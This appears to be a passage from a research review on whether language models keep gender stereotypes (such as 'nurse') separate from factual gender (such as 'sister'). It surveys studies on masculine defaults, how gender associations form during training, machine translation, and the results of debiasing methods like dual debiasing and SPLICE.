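The pronoun columns fit a single scale. Names come out highest, even though "Mary" is feminine only because of who has had the name, so strength doesn't seem to depend on whether gender is part of a word's meaning. (Names may also make a pronoun of either gender more likely, since "Mary is nice, isn't" is a more natural sentence than "The niece is nice, isn't".)

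The gender-word columns don't all fit the prediction. Llama gives "female" about the same probability after "sister" as after "nurse", and it gives "male" a lower probability after "brother" than after "mechanic". Olmo's probabilities are higher for factual nouns (0.17 and 0.15) than for stereotyped ones (0.12 and 0.13), as predicted. Llama's result may be due more to the question than to gender, because few people ask what gender a sister is, and the model may expect some other kind of answer. The balance between "female" and "male" would be a better measure of strength, but Veloso and Schütze report it only for gender words and pronouns combined.

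Averages also can't show whether there is a gap between stereotypes and facts. Most of the stereotyped cues are adjectives, and "the polite person" and "the loyal person" barely suggest a woman. The average of 0.15 could therefore include a value for "nurse" close to the one for "sister", along with many values near zero. Plotting the preference for each of the 200 nouns and adjectives would show whether facts and stereotypes form two clusters. But even a continuous spread would not prove there is only one mechanism, since two mechanisms could produce preferences that overlap in strength.

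### The masculine default

The probability of "she" is far lower after stereotyped nouns than after factual ones, but the probability of "he" is only slightly lower. A constant preference for "he" would have this effect even if Llama treated feminine stereotypes and feminine facts the same way. In the invented example below, the model subtracts 1 from every word's strength and chooses only between "she" and "he".

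| Word | Strength | Preference for "she" after subtracting 1 | Probability of the expected pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sister" | 4 | 3 | 95% |
| "brother" | −4 | −5 | 99% |
| "nurse" | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| "mechanic" | −1 | −2 | 88% |

The default creates a difference of 4 points between the two factual words and 38 points between the two stereotyped ones, because it has little effect when the evidence is strong. Llama's differences are 12 and 41 points. Some of Llama's asymmetry may come from the word lists, because the feminine occupations include "vet", which is a weak cue, and "sewer", which the model may process as the word for a drain.

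Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found a masculine default in an LSTM, a type of language model that was common before transformers. They gave it the openings of sentences about two people, such as "The father likes the woman, because", and recorded how often it rated "he" as more likely than "she". One set used factually gendered nouns and the other stereotyped jobs.

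| The two people | Preferred "he", factual nouns | Preferred "he", stereotyped nouns |
|---|---|---|
| both masculine | 100% | 100% |
| masculine, then feminine | 58.6% | 94.6% |
| feminine, then masculine | 37.0% | 88.8% |
| both feminine | 1.2% | 84.6% |

When the text mentioned two women, such as a bride and a mother, the model almost always predicted "she", but when it mentioned two people in stereotypically female jobs, the model usually predicted "he". Jumelet and colleagues traced part of this preference for "he" to constants that the model adds whatever the input. At the output, the constant was 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", a difference that alone makes "he" about five times as likely. In the training text, "he" was nearly four times as common as "she".

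They conclude that the model predicts "she" only when it has enough evidence that the person is a woman. This could mean that the model treats stereotypes and facts as evidence on a single scale, with stereotypes too weak to overcome the default. It could also mean that the model learned factual gender well but hardly learned feminine stereotypes at all.

### How gender associations form during training

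If stereotypes and facts are the same kind of association, a model should learn both the same way, and it should learn the gender of common words before that of rare ones. Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Birth of Bias* by saving copies of an LSTM as it trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. In each copy, they fitted a gender direction to the vectors of factually gendered words and measured where 54 occupation words fell along it.

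A classifier could separate feminine from masculine words with about 85 percent accuracy after one pass through the training text and 93 percent after three. The occupations spread out along the gender direction over the same period, fastest in the first half of the first pass. "Nurse" became feminine earlier than "receptionist". Van der Wal and colleagues suggest this is because "nurse" was more common in the text (783 occurrences against 66) and more closely associated with feminine words.

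They describe gender bias as an extension of the concept of gender to words that shouldn't have a gender. The results fit that description, but the method makes it hard to find anything else, because a direction fitted to words like "son" and "daughter" will not reveal a second direction used only for stereotypes.

Klein and colleagues repeated the analysis on their Dutch BERT model, where gender information took much longer to form than in the LSTM. The classifier's accuracy was at chance before training, passed 68 percent after two passes through the text and levelled off after about twenty. A single number in each word's vector came to hold most of the gender information in the LSTM, but not in BERT, where removing the most informative number barely changed the classifier's accuracy.

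Larger models also acquire stereotypes early. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved copies of models on benchmarks covering gender, race and other categories. In OLMo 2 1B, stereotyping rose fastest during the first 7 percent of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They also counted how often the words in each stereotype occurred together in samples of the training text. After 2,000 training steps, the models already preferred a stereotype more strongly if its words occurred together more often than those of the opposite statement.

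Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes from the same word patterns they use to learn language in general. This is probably the best evidence that models need no special process to learn stereotypes. However, they didn't track facts such as the gender of "sister", so the study can't show whether models learn facts the same way.

*Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that bias can emerge suddenly and doesn't always follow general performance. Stopping the training of Pythia-6.9b early would have made it 92.5 percent fairer by the paper's measure, but lowered its accuracy on a word prediction test by 1.7 percent. So at least some of the model's occupational bias formed after most of its language ability. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Thaler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo-7B amplifies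 the gender associations in its training text, so the strength of a word's gender association doesn't depend only on how often the word occurs near "she".

### When the context contradicts the word

A model given "The nurse said that he was tired" should revise its prediction of the nurse's gender. If the sentence begins with "The sister" instead, the model should interpret "he" as someone else.

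The probability a model gives "he" after "The sister said that" can't show whether the model treats a stereotype and a fact as different kinds of thing, because "he" is grammatical there if it refers to another person. *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020) used similar sentences, such as "The aunt heard that he had won the lottery". Two recurrent models gave "he" a lower probability than "she", but the choice of pronoun had no significant effect on how well they predicted the last word. The models may have linked "he" to another person, or the mismatch may no longer have affected their predictions by the end of the sentence.

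*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) gives a clearer answer because it sorted a model's continuations by whether they mentioned the person in the original noun phrase again. The gender nearly always matched the noun when they did, and mismatches were more common when they didn't. The model's use of gender therefore depended on whom the text was about, as it should with a word like "sister".

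Reflexive pronouns avoid the problem that a pronoun might refer to someone else, since "himself" in "The nurse hurt himself" can only refer to the nurse. *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (2018) tested such sentences with stereotyped nouns. One of two recurrent models gave a lower probability to reflexives that clashed with the stereotype, and the other showed no reliable effect. Adding sentences like "The sister hurt himself", where the pronoun contradicts the noun's definition, would allow a direct comparison with stereotype clashes.

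In the Dutch BERT model, even an explicit statement of gender doesn't always override a stereotype. The model's vectors for professions fell on the correct side of the gender direction in 82.5 percent of sentences that matched the stereotype and 43.7 percent of those that contradicted it. For women in stereotypically male jobs, the vector was on the feminine side in only 9 percent of sentences with an unmarked noun such as *directeur* ("director"), but in 83 percent of those with a feminine form such as *directrice*.

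*Directrice* means a female director, so its meaning outweighed the stereotype about the job. But a single scale would also predict this, because *directrice* refers only to women and should score as strongly feminine. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the gender direction may also partly reflect feminine endings.

### Context and default in machine translation

Translation makes the conflict easy to observe. English "the housekeeper" has no grammatical gender, but an Italian translation normally has to be masculine or feminine. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,582 pairs of English sentences that differed only in whether a later pronoun identified the person as "he" or "she". A model passed only if it translated both sentences with the right gender. A third version, with "they", tested which gender the model used by default.

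TowerPlus is a version of Google's Gemma 2 with further training for translation. In translation into Spanish, Gemma 2 passed the test on 20.4 percent of pairs and TowerPlus passed on 87.0 percent. But the share of sentences with "they" that were translated as masculine also rose, from 87.4 to 92.8 percent. So TowerPlus followed the context much better but still defaulted to the masculine. Grammar may explain part of that default, since Spanish traditionally uses masculine forms for people of unknown gender.

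Manna and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that attended most to "he" or "she" when the model produced the Italian, French or Spanish article, and switched off the top few. They used only sentences the model had originally translated correctly. The table shows how often the model then came to favour the wrong gender in Italian.

| Model | Heads switched off | Feminine changed to masculine | Masculine changed to feminine |
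|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| TowerPlus | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% |

Switching off random heads had almost no effect, so the models seem to use a few specific heads to carry "she" to the article, where it overrides a default that comes from elsewhere. The models may also use "he", but the default usually gives the masculine form even without it.

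This is good evidence that models can process explicit gender and default gender through partly different components. But the explicit gender came from a separate word, and none of the sentences tested a noun like "sister", so the same heads might carry gender from both "sister" and "nurse". Translations that went against a stereotype also generally changed more often than those that matched one, as expected if the stereotype and the pronoun contribute to the same total.

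### Can a model recognise a stereotype by reasoning?

A model might process "nurse" and "sister" in the same way and still recognise, when it reasons in words, that only "sister" specifies a person's gender. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) gave five older open models ambiguous questions with a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and "cannot be determined", which was always correct. They compared the models' direct answers with their answers after the instruction "Let's think step by step".

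Reasoning raised some models' scores and lowered others'. On the BBQ benchmark, the share of correct answers rose from 43 to 76 percent for Llama-8B and from 64 to 95 percent for Mistral-7B. On StereoSet, it fell from 78 to 69 percent for Qwen-32B. Some chains of reasoning were logically sound but still ended in a biased answer.

In three Qwen models, reasoning made attention more balanced between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical options. However, classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could usually still predict which type of answer the model would choose. Pearman and colleagues conclude that the bias remains in the model and that reasoning changes it only superficially. The classifiers' success is weak evidence for this, because a classifier should be able to predict a model's answer from its internal vectors on almost any question, whether or not bias is involved.

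The correct answers show that these models can sometimes treat a stereotype as insufficient evidence. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the difference between a stereotype and a definition, but denies that this shows how the model represents them. The benchmarks also lack matching questions in which a word like "sister" determines the answer, so they can't show whether a model would choose "cannot be determined" even then, out of general caution.

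### If context overrides stereotypes but not meanings

A model could let context override "nurse" but not "sister" even if it places both words on a single scale of strength. Suppose that "nurse" has a strength of 1, "sister" has a strength of 4, and a masculine cue in the context subtracts 3. The total for "nurse" is then −2, so the model switches to "he", while the total for "sister" is 1, so it keeps "she". The best argument against a single scale is that the model must distinguish the two words somewhere to behave this way. In this example it does so by strength alone, without representing the fact that sisters are female by definition.

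To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to test a stereotype and a fact of equal strength in a context strong enough to override both if only strength matters. The table shows what would happen with a context that subtracts 6.

| Word | Strength alone | In context, if only strength matters | In context, if meanings can't be overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical stereotype | 1 | −5 | −5 |
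| Strong stereotype | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| "sister" | 4 | −2 | 4 |

For example, a researcher could give the model "The nurse adjusted his tie and shaved his beard. The nurse is nice, isn't", and then the same text with "sister" in place of "nurse". In the first text, "his" most likely refers to the nurse, so the next word should be "he". In the second, "his" has to refer to someone else, so the next word should still be "she". If a model made this distinction between words it treats as equally feminine without context, the strength of their association with women could not explain it alone.

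Such a model could still use one gender signal for both words, as long as it also represented for which words the context can override it. Bolukbasi and colleagues found something similar in word embeddings, where a second direction separates words like "brother" from words like "nurse". Bias and knowledge could therefore share the signal that leads to "she", while the model separately represents how easily context can override that signal.

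First names would make a good test of whether a model treats stereotypes and facts differently. In Llama, names like "Mary" lead to "she" with a higher average probability than nouns like "sister", even though a man can be called Mary but can't be a sister. If context overrode "Mary" more easily than "sister", the model would be using something other than the strength of each word's association with "she".

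## Can stereotypes be removed while gender knowledge is kept?

A single successful edit to a model would refute inseparability, the strongest reading of entanglement. After such an edit, "nurse" would no longer make "she" more likely but "sister" still would, and the edit would also work on words that weren't used to design it. A failed edit is much weaker evidence for inseparability, because the researchers may have picked the wrong neurons, removed too much, or given their method no examples of knowledge to protect. Failures are stronger evidence when a method was designed to protect facts and still damages them.

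A successful edit doesn't show that the model kept stereotypes and facts apart beforehand, because an edit can separate predictions that had shared a signal, as in the invented model with the single signal $g$.

### What early debiasing methods cost

To recognise a success, researchers need to measure bias and knowledge together. *DiFair* did this with 2,506 sentences, each with one gendered word hidden. In 984 of them another word reveals the gender, and in the other 1,522 nothing does. For each sentence, the benchmark takes the probabilities of the model's top masculine word and its top feminine word and calculates the gap between them. If $K$ is the average gap on sentences with a gender cue, and $F$ is 1 minus the average gap on sentences without one, the combined score is

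$$\frac{2KF}{K+F}$$

A human annotator scored 94 percent and the best model scored 70 percent. One weakness is that the gap doesn't measure direction, so a model that confidently chooses "he" where the sentence requires "she" gets as much credit as one that chooses "she".

The benchmark covered five debiasing methods, all on models that fill in blanks. Two of them, counterfactual data and ADELE, train on text with the gendered words swapped, but ADELE puts the changes in small added modules. Dropout switches off more of the network at random during training. Orthogonal projection removes gender directions from internal vectors, and Auto-Debias searches for prompts that bring out bias and trains the model to respond to them equally. These are the results for BERT base, in percentage points:

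| Method | Gap without a gender cue (ideally 0) | Gap with a gender cue (ideally 100) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36.1 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Counterfactual data | 13.6 | 34.1 | 48.9 |
| ADELE | 19.8 | 34.3 | 48.1 |
| Dropout | 31.4 | 55.2 | 61.2 |
| Orthogonal projection | 39.5 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| Auto-Debias | 8.2 | 13.9 | 24.2 |

Auto-Debias shrank both gaps by about 76 percent, so it removed gender in general rather than just bias. Counterfactual data was somewhat more selective, reducing the gaps by 62 and 41 percent. Only three of the 15 combinations of model and method in the main results improved the combined score. All three used dropout, and the largest gain was 1.6 points.

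One of those three, dropout in RoBERTa base, was a small success. It reduced the gap without a cue from 26.6 to 21.1 and barely changed the gap with a cue (58.0 to 57.3). But the same method reduced BERT large's gap with a cue from 64.8 to 19.7, so the RoBERTa result may be partly due to chance in training.

### How dual debiasing changes the weights

Limisiewicz and colleagues' dual debiasing, unlike those methods, uses examples of the knowledge it should protect. It edits the second matrix of several MLP blocks, the one that turns neuron activations into the vector a block adds to the residual stream. For each block, the procedure is roughly as follows:

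1. Run the model on 2,409 prompts about professions with no factual gender, such as "The salesperson laughed because", and on 286 prompts with nouns such as "king" and "queen". Record the neuron activations, and find the block output that would make the gendered pronoun most likely.
2. Find the directions in the block's output that vary with the stereotype.
3. Check how strongly each of these directions also varies with factual gender. Keep a direction only if its link to stereotypes is less than about a twentieth of its link to factual gender.
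4. Remove the other directions by multiplying the matrix by a projection.

If $S$ is the original matrix and the method removes only one direction, a vector $b$ of length 1, the new matrix is

$$S_{\text{new}} = (I - bb^{\top})\,S$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Whatever the neurons do, the block can no longer write anything along $b$. The real method first rescales the space so that all directions vary equally, and undoes the rescaling afterwards.

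The rule in step 3 prioritizes removing bias. For example, the method would remove a direction with a strength of 1 for stereotypes and 5 for facts, even though that direction mostly concerns facts, because 1 is more than a twentieth of 5. It would keep a direction with strengths of 1 and 40.

Limisiewicz and colleagues edited 12 blocks of Llama 2 13B this way, removing 304 to 782 directions from each and keeping 12 to 22. The edits erased about 99 percent of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54 to 69 percent of the covariance with factual gender. The two signals therefore overlap considerably in these blocks, although a more cautious threshold would have preserved more of the factual signal.

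The researchers also found that factual gender was concentrated in a few directions, while stereotypes were spread across many. This suggests that the two signals are at least partly distinct. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, though, since 219 professions can vary in more ways than 26 gendered nouns.

### Results on stereotypes and facts

To measure the effect on predictions, Limisiewicz and colleagues used professions that they had left out of the editing prompts. Each had a stereotype score $x_s$ and a factual score $x_f$, from −1 (feminine) to 1 (masculine). They then fitted

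$$P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b_0$$

so that $a_s$ measures how much stereotypes affect the choice of pronoun and $a_f$ measures how much factual gender does. The table shows how much of each effect remained after the edit, with and without the step that protects facts.

| Model | Facts protected? | Stereotype effect left | Factual effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | no | 50% | 55% |
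| | yes | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | no | 40% | 49% |
| | yes | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | no | 32% | 47% |
| | yes | 53% | 63% |

Dual debiasing removed about half of the stereotype effect and more than a third of the factual effect, so it is only modestly selective. In Llama 2 13B, protecting facts restored more of the factual effect than of the stereotype effect. In Llama 3 8B, it restored 21 points of the stereotype effect and 16 of the factual effect, so it mainly weakened the edit. The coefficients may also exaggerate both losses, because they shrink whenever the model moves probability from "he" and "she" to other words.

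About half of the stereotype effect survived in Llama 2 13B even though the edited blocks had lost 99 percent of their covariance with stereotypes. The surviving effect presumably reaches the output through attention heads and the blocks that the researchers didn't edit. If so, the method had limited success on stereotypes partly because it edited only some of the components that carry them, and this result is little evidence about whether stereotypes can be separated from facts.

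General ability suffered slightly. Accuracy on two sets of science questions fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 points across the three models.

### Results on translation

Limisiewicz and colleagues also edited ALMA-R, a version of Llama 2 13B trained for translation, using prompts in which the model has to choose a gendered word, such as German "der" or "die" before a profession. They tested it on English sentences in which a pronoun reveals someone's gender, and scored whether the translation gave that person's profession the right gender.

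The stereotype gap in the table is how much better the model does on people whose gender matches the stereotype of their job. The gender gap is how much better it does on men than on women.

| Version of ALMA-R | German, stereotype gap | German, gender gap | Czech, stereotype gap | Czech, gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unmodified | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| edited, facts not protected | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
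| edited, weak protection | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| edited, strong protection | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

Without protection, the edit reduced stereotyping but made the model worse at translating references to women correctly, relative to men. Protecting factual gender mostly fixed this in German, although strong protection overcorrected and left the model worse on men. In Czech, the gender gap was more than three times its original size even with strong protection. Translations from English also matched the reference texts less closely after every edit.

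Stereotypes seem to rely on some of the same internal mechanisms across languages. Editing the model with German prompts alone reduced the Czech stereotype gap from 26.3 to 15.1, while editing it with Czech prompts reduced the gap slightly less, to 17.2.

### A projection that leaves the factual direction alone

Dual debiasing has to keep or discard each direction whole. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, avoid this choice with a method called SPLICE. It looks for a matrix $P$ that erases the stereotype direction $s$ and leaves the factual direction $f$ exactly as it was:

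$$Ps = 0, \qquad Pf = f$$

For example, let $s$ be (1, 0) and $f$ be (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees apart. An ordinary projection removes $s$ by setting the first coordinate to zero, so $f$ becomes (0, 0.6) and loses 40 percent of its length. SPLICE instead maps any vector $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(1.33x_2, x_2)$, which sends $s$ to (0, 0) and leaves $f$ unchanged.

The directions don't have to be perpendicular, but they must differ, and SPLICE can stretch vectors more as the directions get closer. In the example, it turns (0, 1) into (1.33, 1), which is 1.67 times as long. In general the factor is $1/\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $f$. Dunefsky and Cohan found an angle of 15 degrees between the pronoun and occupation directions in GPT-Neo. At that angle the factor would be 3.9, so SPLICE would greatly magnify anything else the vector contained along the stretched direction.

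Holstege and colleagues applied SPLICE to the final vectors of three Llama models without retraining them. They compared it with LEACE, the erasure method that dual debiasing builds on. LEACE makes the smallest change that removes the stereotype and doesn't try to protect facts. They measured the factor by which a one-point rise in a word's stereotype or factual score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means the score has no effect.

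| Model | Stereotype, unmodified | Stereotype, SPLICE | Fact, unmodified | Fact, LEACE | Fact, SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE removed the stereotype effect and reversed it slightly. On a logarithmic scale, where effects are additive, the factual effect after SPLICE was 116 to 117 percent of its original size in the Llama 2 models and 88 percent in Llama 3 8B. LEACE also removed the stereotype effect and kept 69 to 93 percent of the factual effect.

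This is the best evidence that stereotypes and factual gender knowledge can be separated. If they were the same thing inside these models, no projection could remove one and strengthen the other. Earlier probes by Limisiewicz and Mareček gave similar but much less clear evidence in BERT and ELECTRA.

The result's implications for the mechanism are less certain. Let $d$ be the direction that determines the model's choice between "he" and "she". By the same algebra as in observable propagation, applying SPLICE to the final vector $x$ has the same effect as reading the original $x$ along a new direction, $P^{\top}d$. The final vector must therefore contain enough information to distinguish stereotyped from factual gender, for instance about which words are professions. But the unmodified model reads $x$ along $d$, where the two are mixed. It could still have produced both predictions through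 one gender signal and kept the distinguishing information elsewhere in the vector.

Holstege and colleagues also asked the models who a pronoun refers to, in sentences such as "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because he won the lottery". In two of the three models, SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other projections, especially on sentences that contradict a stereotype. It sometimes failed in middle layers, so stereotypes and gender knowledge may be cleanly separable only near the output.

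### Choosing neurons more carefully

Veloso and Schütze simply switched off the neurons with the highest scores, and this weakened the model's knowledge of words like "sister". *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) shows why choosing neurons this way can go wrong and proposes a more careful selection.

They first traced how Llama-7B continues "The nurse is a" with "woman" and "The guard is a" with "man". Some of the important neurons were "gender neurons", whose activations had opposite signs for the two professions.

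| Neuron | Words it promotes when positive | Activation for "nurse" | Activation for "guard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 11 | herself, woman, actress | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| MLP, layer 14 | himself, male, his | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| attention, layer 18 | himself, gentleman, male | −0.41 | 0.38 |
| MLP, layer 20 | herself, mother, woman, daughter, sister | 1.09 | −0.03 |

These neurons separate women from men much more clearly than most published GKnow neurons do. They also link stereotyped professions to factually gendered words such as "mother" and "sister", as we would expect if stereotypes reused the model's factual gender signal. But the study didn't check whether "sister" in the prompt activates the same neurons.

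Other important neurons had nothing to do with gender. These "general neurons" are in the first few layers and respond to the marker at the start of the text. When Yu and Ananiadou switched off two of them, reading comprehension fell from 63.5 to 31.5 percent and arithmetic from 51.9 to 7.5 percent. Both neurons ranked in the top ten for gender bias when averaged over 1,000 prompts, so switching off the top ten "bias neurons" would have severely damaged the model's general abilities.

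Their selection method therefore has three steps:

1. Find 150 candidates: the 50 MLP neurons and 50 attention neurons that most directly raise the probability of the gendered answer, and the 50 earlier MLP neurons that do most to activate those attention neurons.
2. Discard any that matter mainly at the start marker.
3. Switch off each remaining neuron alone, measure the effect on gender bias and arithmetic, and choose 50 that reduce the bias without harming the arithmetic.

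The table shows the effect of switching off the final 50. The StereoSet score is the iCAT score described earlier, where 100 is ideal. The WinoGender gap compares how well the model predicts sentences that differ only in gender, and is ideally 0. The last column gives the largest drop, in percentage points, across four tests of physical common sense, science, reading and arithmetic.

| Model | StereoSet score | WinoGender gap | Largest loss of general ability |
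|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 58.5 → 61.6 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 58.9 → 58.9 | 1.02 → 0.84 | 0.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 → 61.0 | 1.16 → 1.05 | 0.6 |
| Llava-7B | 60.0 → 60.3 | 1.17 → 1.10 | 0.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 59.9 → 61.4 | 0.98 → 0.79 | 2.5 |

The models kept nearly all of their general ability, but also most of their bias. The WinoGender gap shrank by 6 to 19 percent.

None of the four ability tests covers factual gender, so the effect on how the model handles words like "sister" is unknown. There is reason to expect some harm, because the method selects neurons that make "woman" and "man" unequally likely, and a model might use the same neurons after "sister". Neither bias measure would detect this harm. In Vicuna, a cruder method that switched off the neurons with the largest activations achieved an excellent WinoGender gap of 0.13, even though it reduced the model to chance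 on the common sense test and left it unable to do any arithmetic. Adding factual prompts to the third step would be an easy way to look for neurons that affect only stereotypes.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a way to edit models using features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. The paper applies it to a classifier that predicts people's professions from a language model's internal vectors for their biographies. Gender and profession are correlated in the classifier's training data, so it may learn to rely on gender. A person inspects the features in the classifier's circuit and switches off those that shouldn't affect the prediction. The researchers switched off a feature that detects female-related words in biographies of women. Another feature responds to nursing words such as "RN", which are legitimate evidence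 of a profession.

This method separates gender from profession, not stereotypes from facts. It deliberately removes factual gender information, such as the gender indicated by "she". That is reasonable for a classifier that doesn't need gender, but it would harm a model that has to choose pronouns. The result also shows only that early features can distinguish "she" from "nurse". The feature for "nurse" may still activate a female feature later in the model.

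Later studies kept the same goal. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that the method made a classifier less dependent on gender, and that autoencoders trained for a specific subject improved it further. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a faster alternative that needs fewer features. Its results on three models include accuracy on professions and "gender leakage", for which the best score is 50 percent, meaning that gender can't be predicted better than by chance. A model that retained information about which biographies were about women would score badly on leakage.

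### Fine-tuning with facts to protect

*UGID* (Ding, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both bias and factual gender for a method that retrains selected layers. For ten pairs of stereotyped occupations, such as "doctor" and "nurse", the training makes the model's attention patterns and internal vectors similar whether the prompt contains "he" or "she", and evens out the probabilities of the two pronouns. For six other pairs used as anchors, such as "king" and "queen", it penalises any departure from the original model's predictions.

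In Llama-3-8B, the average bias ratio, which is 1 when the model favours neither gender, fell from 7.14 to 0.94, and from 9.00 to 1.06 on less familiar prompts. Accuracy on the factual pairs stayed at 100 percent, including on pairs not used in training. Four other models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, also kept 100 percent accuracy, with average bias ratios between 0.94 and 1.15 on familiar prompts.

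This apparently complete success rests on a very coarse test of factual gender. The published accuracies for gender are all multiples of 25 percent, which suggests a test with about four items. Llama got 90 percent of factual prompts right after Veloso and Schütze switched off 50 neurons, and a model with that accuracy would score 100 percent on four random items about two times in three. Accuracy also doesn't reflect a drop in the model's confidence if the right answer still ranks first.

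The method's success is also weak evidence about the model's original mechanism. When Ding and colleagues dropped the requirements on attention and internal vectors, the bias ratio was still 1.03. When they also dropped the requirement on pronoun probabilities, it rose to 4.56. Training the output directly therefore accounted for nearly all of the measurable effect, and it could have taught the model a new distinction between occupations and words like "king". Ding and colleagues argue that the anchors are essential, but their published comparison lists no version without them, and every version in it scored 100 percent on the factual pairs.

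### How the methods compare

The percentages in this table come from different tests, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Method | What it changes | Bias removed | Factual gender retained | Did anyone measure factual gender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual data (BERT base) | the model's weights, by retraining | 62% of the gap without a cue | 59% of the gap with a cue | yes, but not whether the gender was right |
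| Dual debiasing | second matrix of 9 to 12 MLP blocks | 45–51% of the stereotype effect | 60–64% of the effect | yes |
| SPLICE | final vector | all, with a slight reversal | 88–117% of the effect, on a log scale | yes |
| Yu and Ananiadou's neuron editing | 50 neurons | 6–19% of the WinoGender gap | unknown | no |
| Sparse feature circuits | features used by a classifier | reliance on gender of any kind | removed on purpose | only as something to eliminate |
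| UGID | selected layers, by retraining | nearly all on familiar prompts | 100% accuracy | yes, on very few words |

SPLICE and dual debiasing can be compared most closely because both studies tested the same three Llama models on professions with stereotype and factual scores. SPLICE removed more of the stereotype and kept more of the factual knowledge, even though it changes only the final vector. Some of its advantage may come from measuring odds instead of differences in probability, and some from acting at the end of the model, where no later layer can restore the stereotype. Running both methods on GKnow's factual and stereotyped prompts, with the same measure, would show how much of the factual loss under dual debiasing was avoidable.
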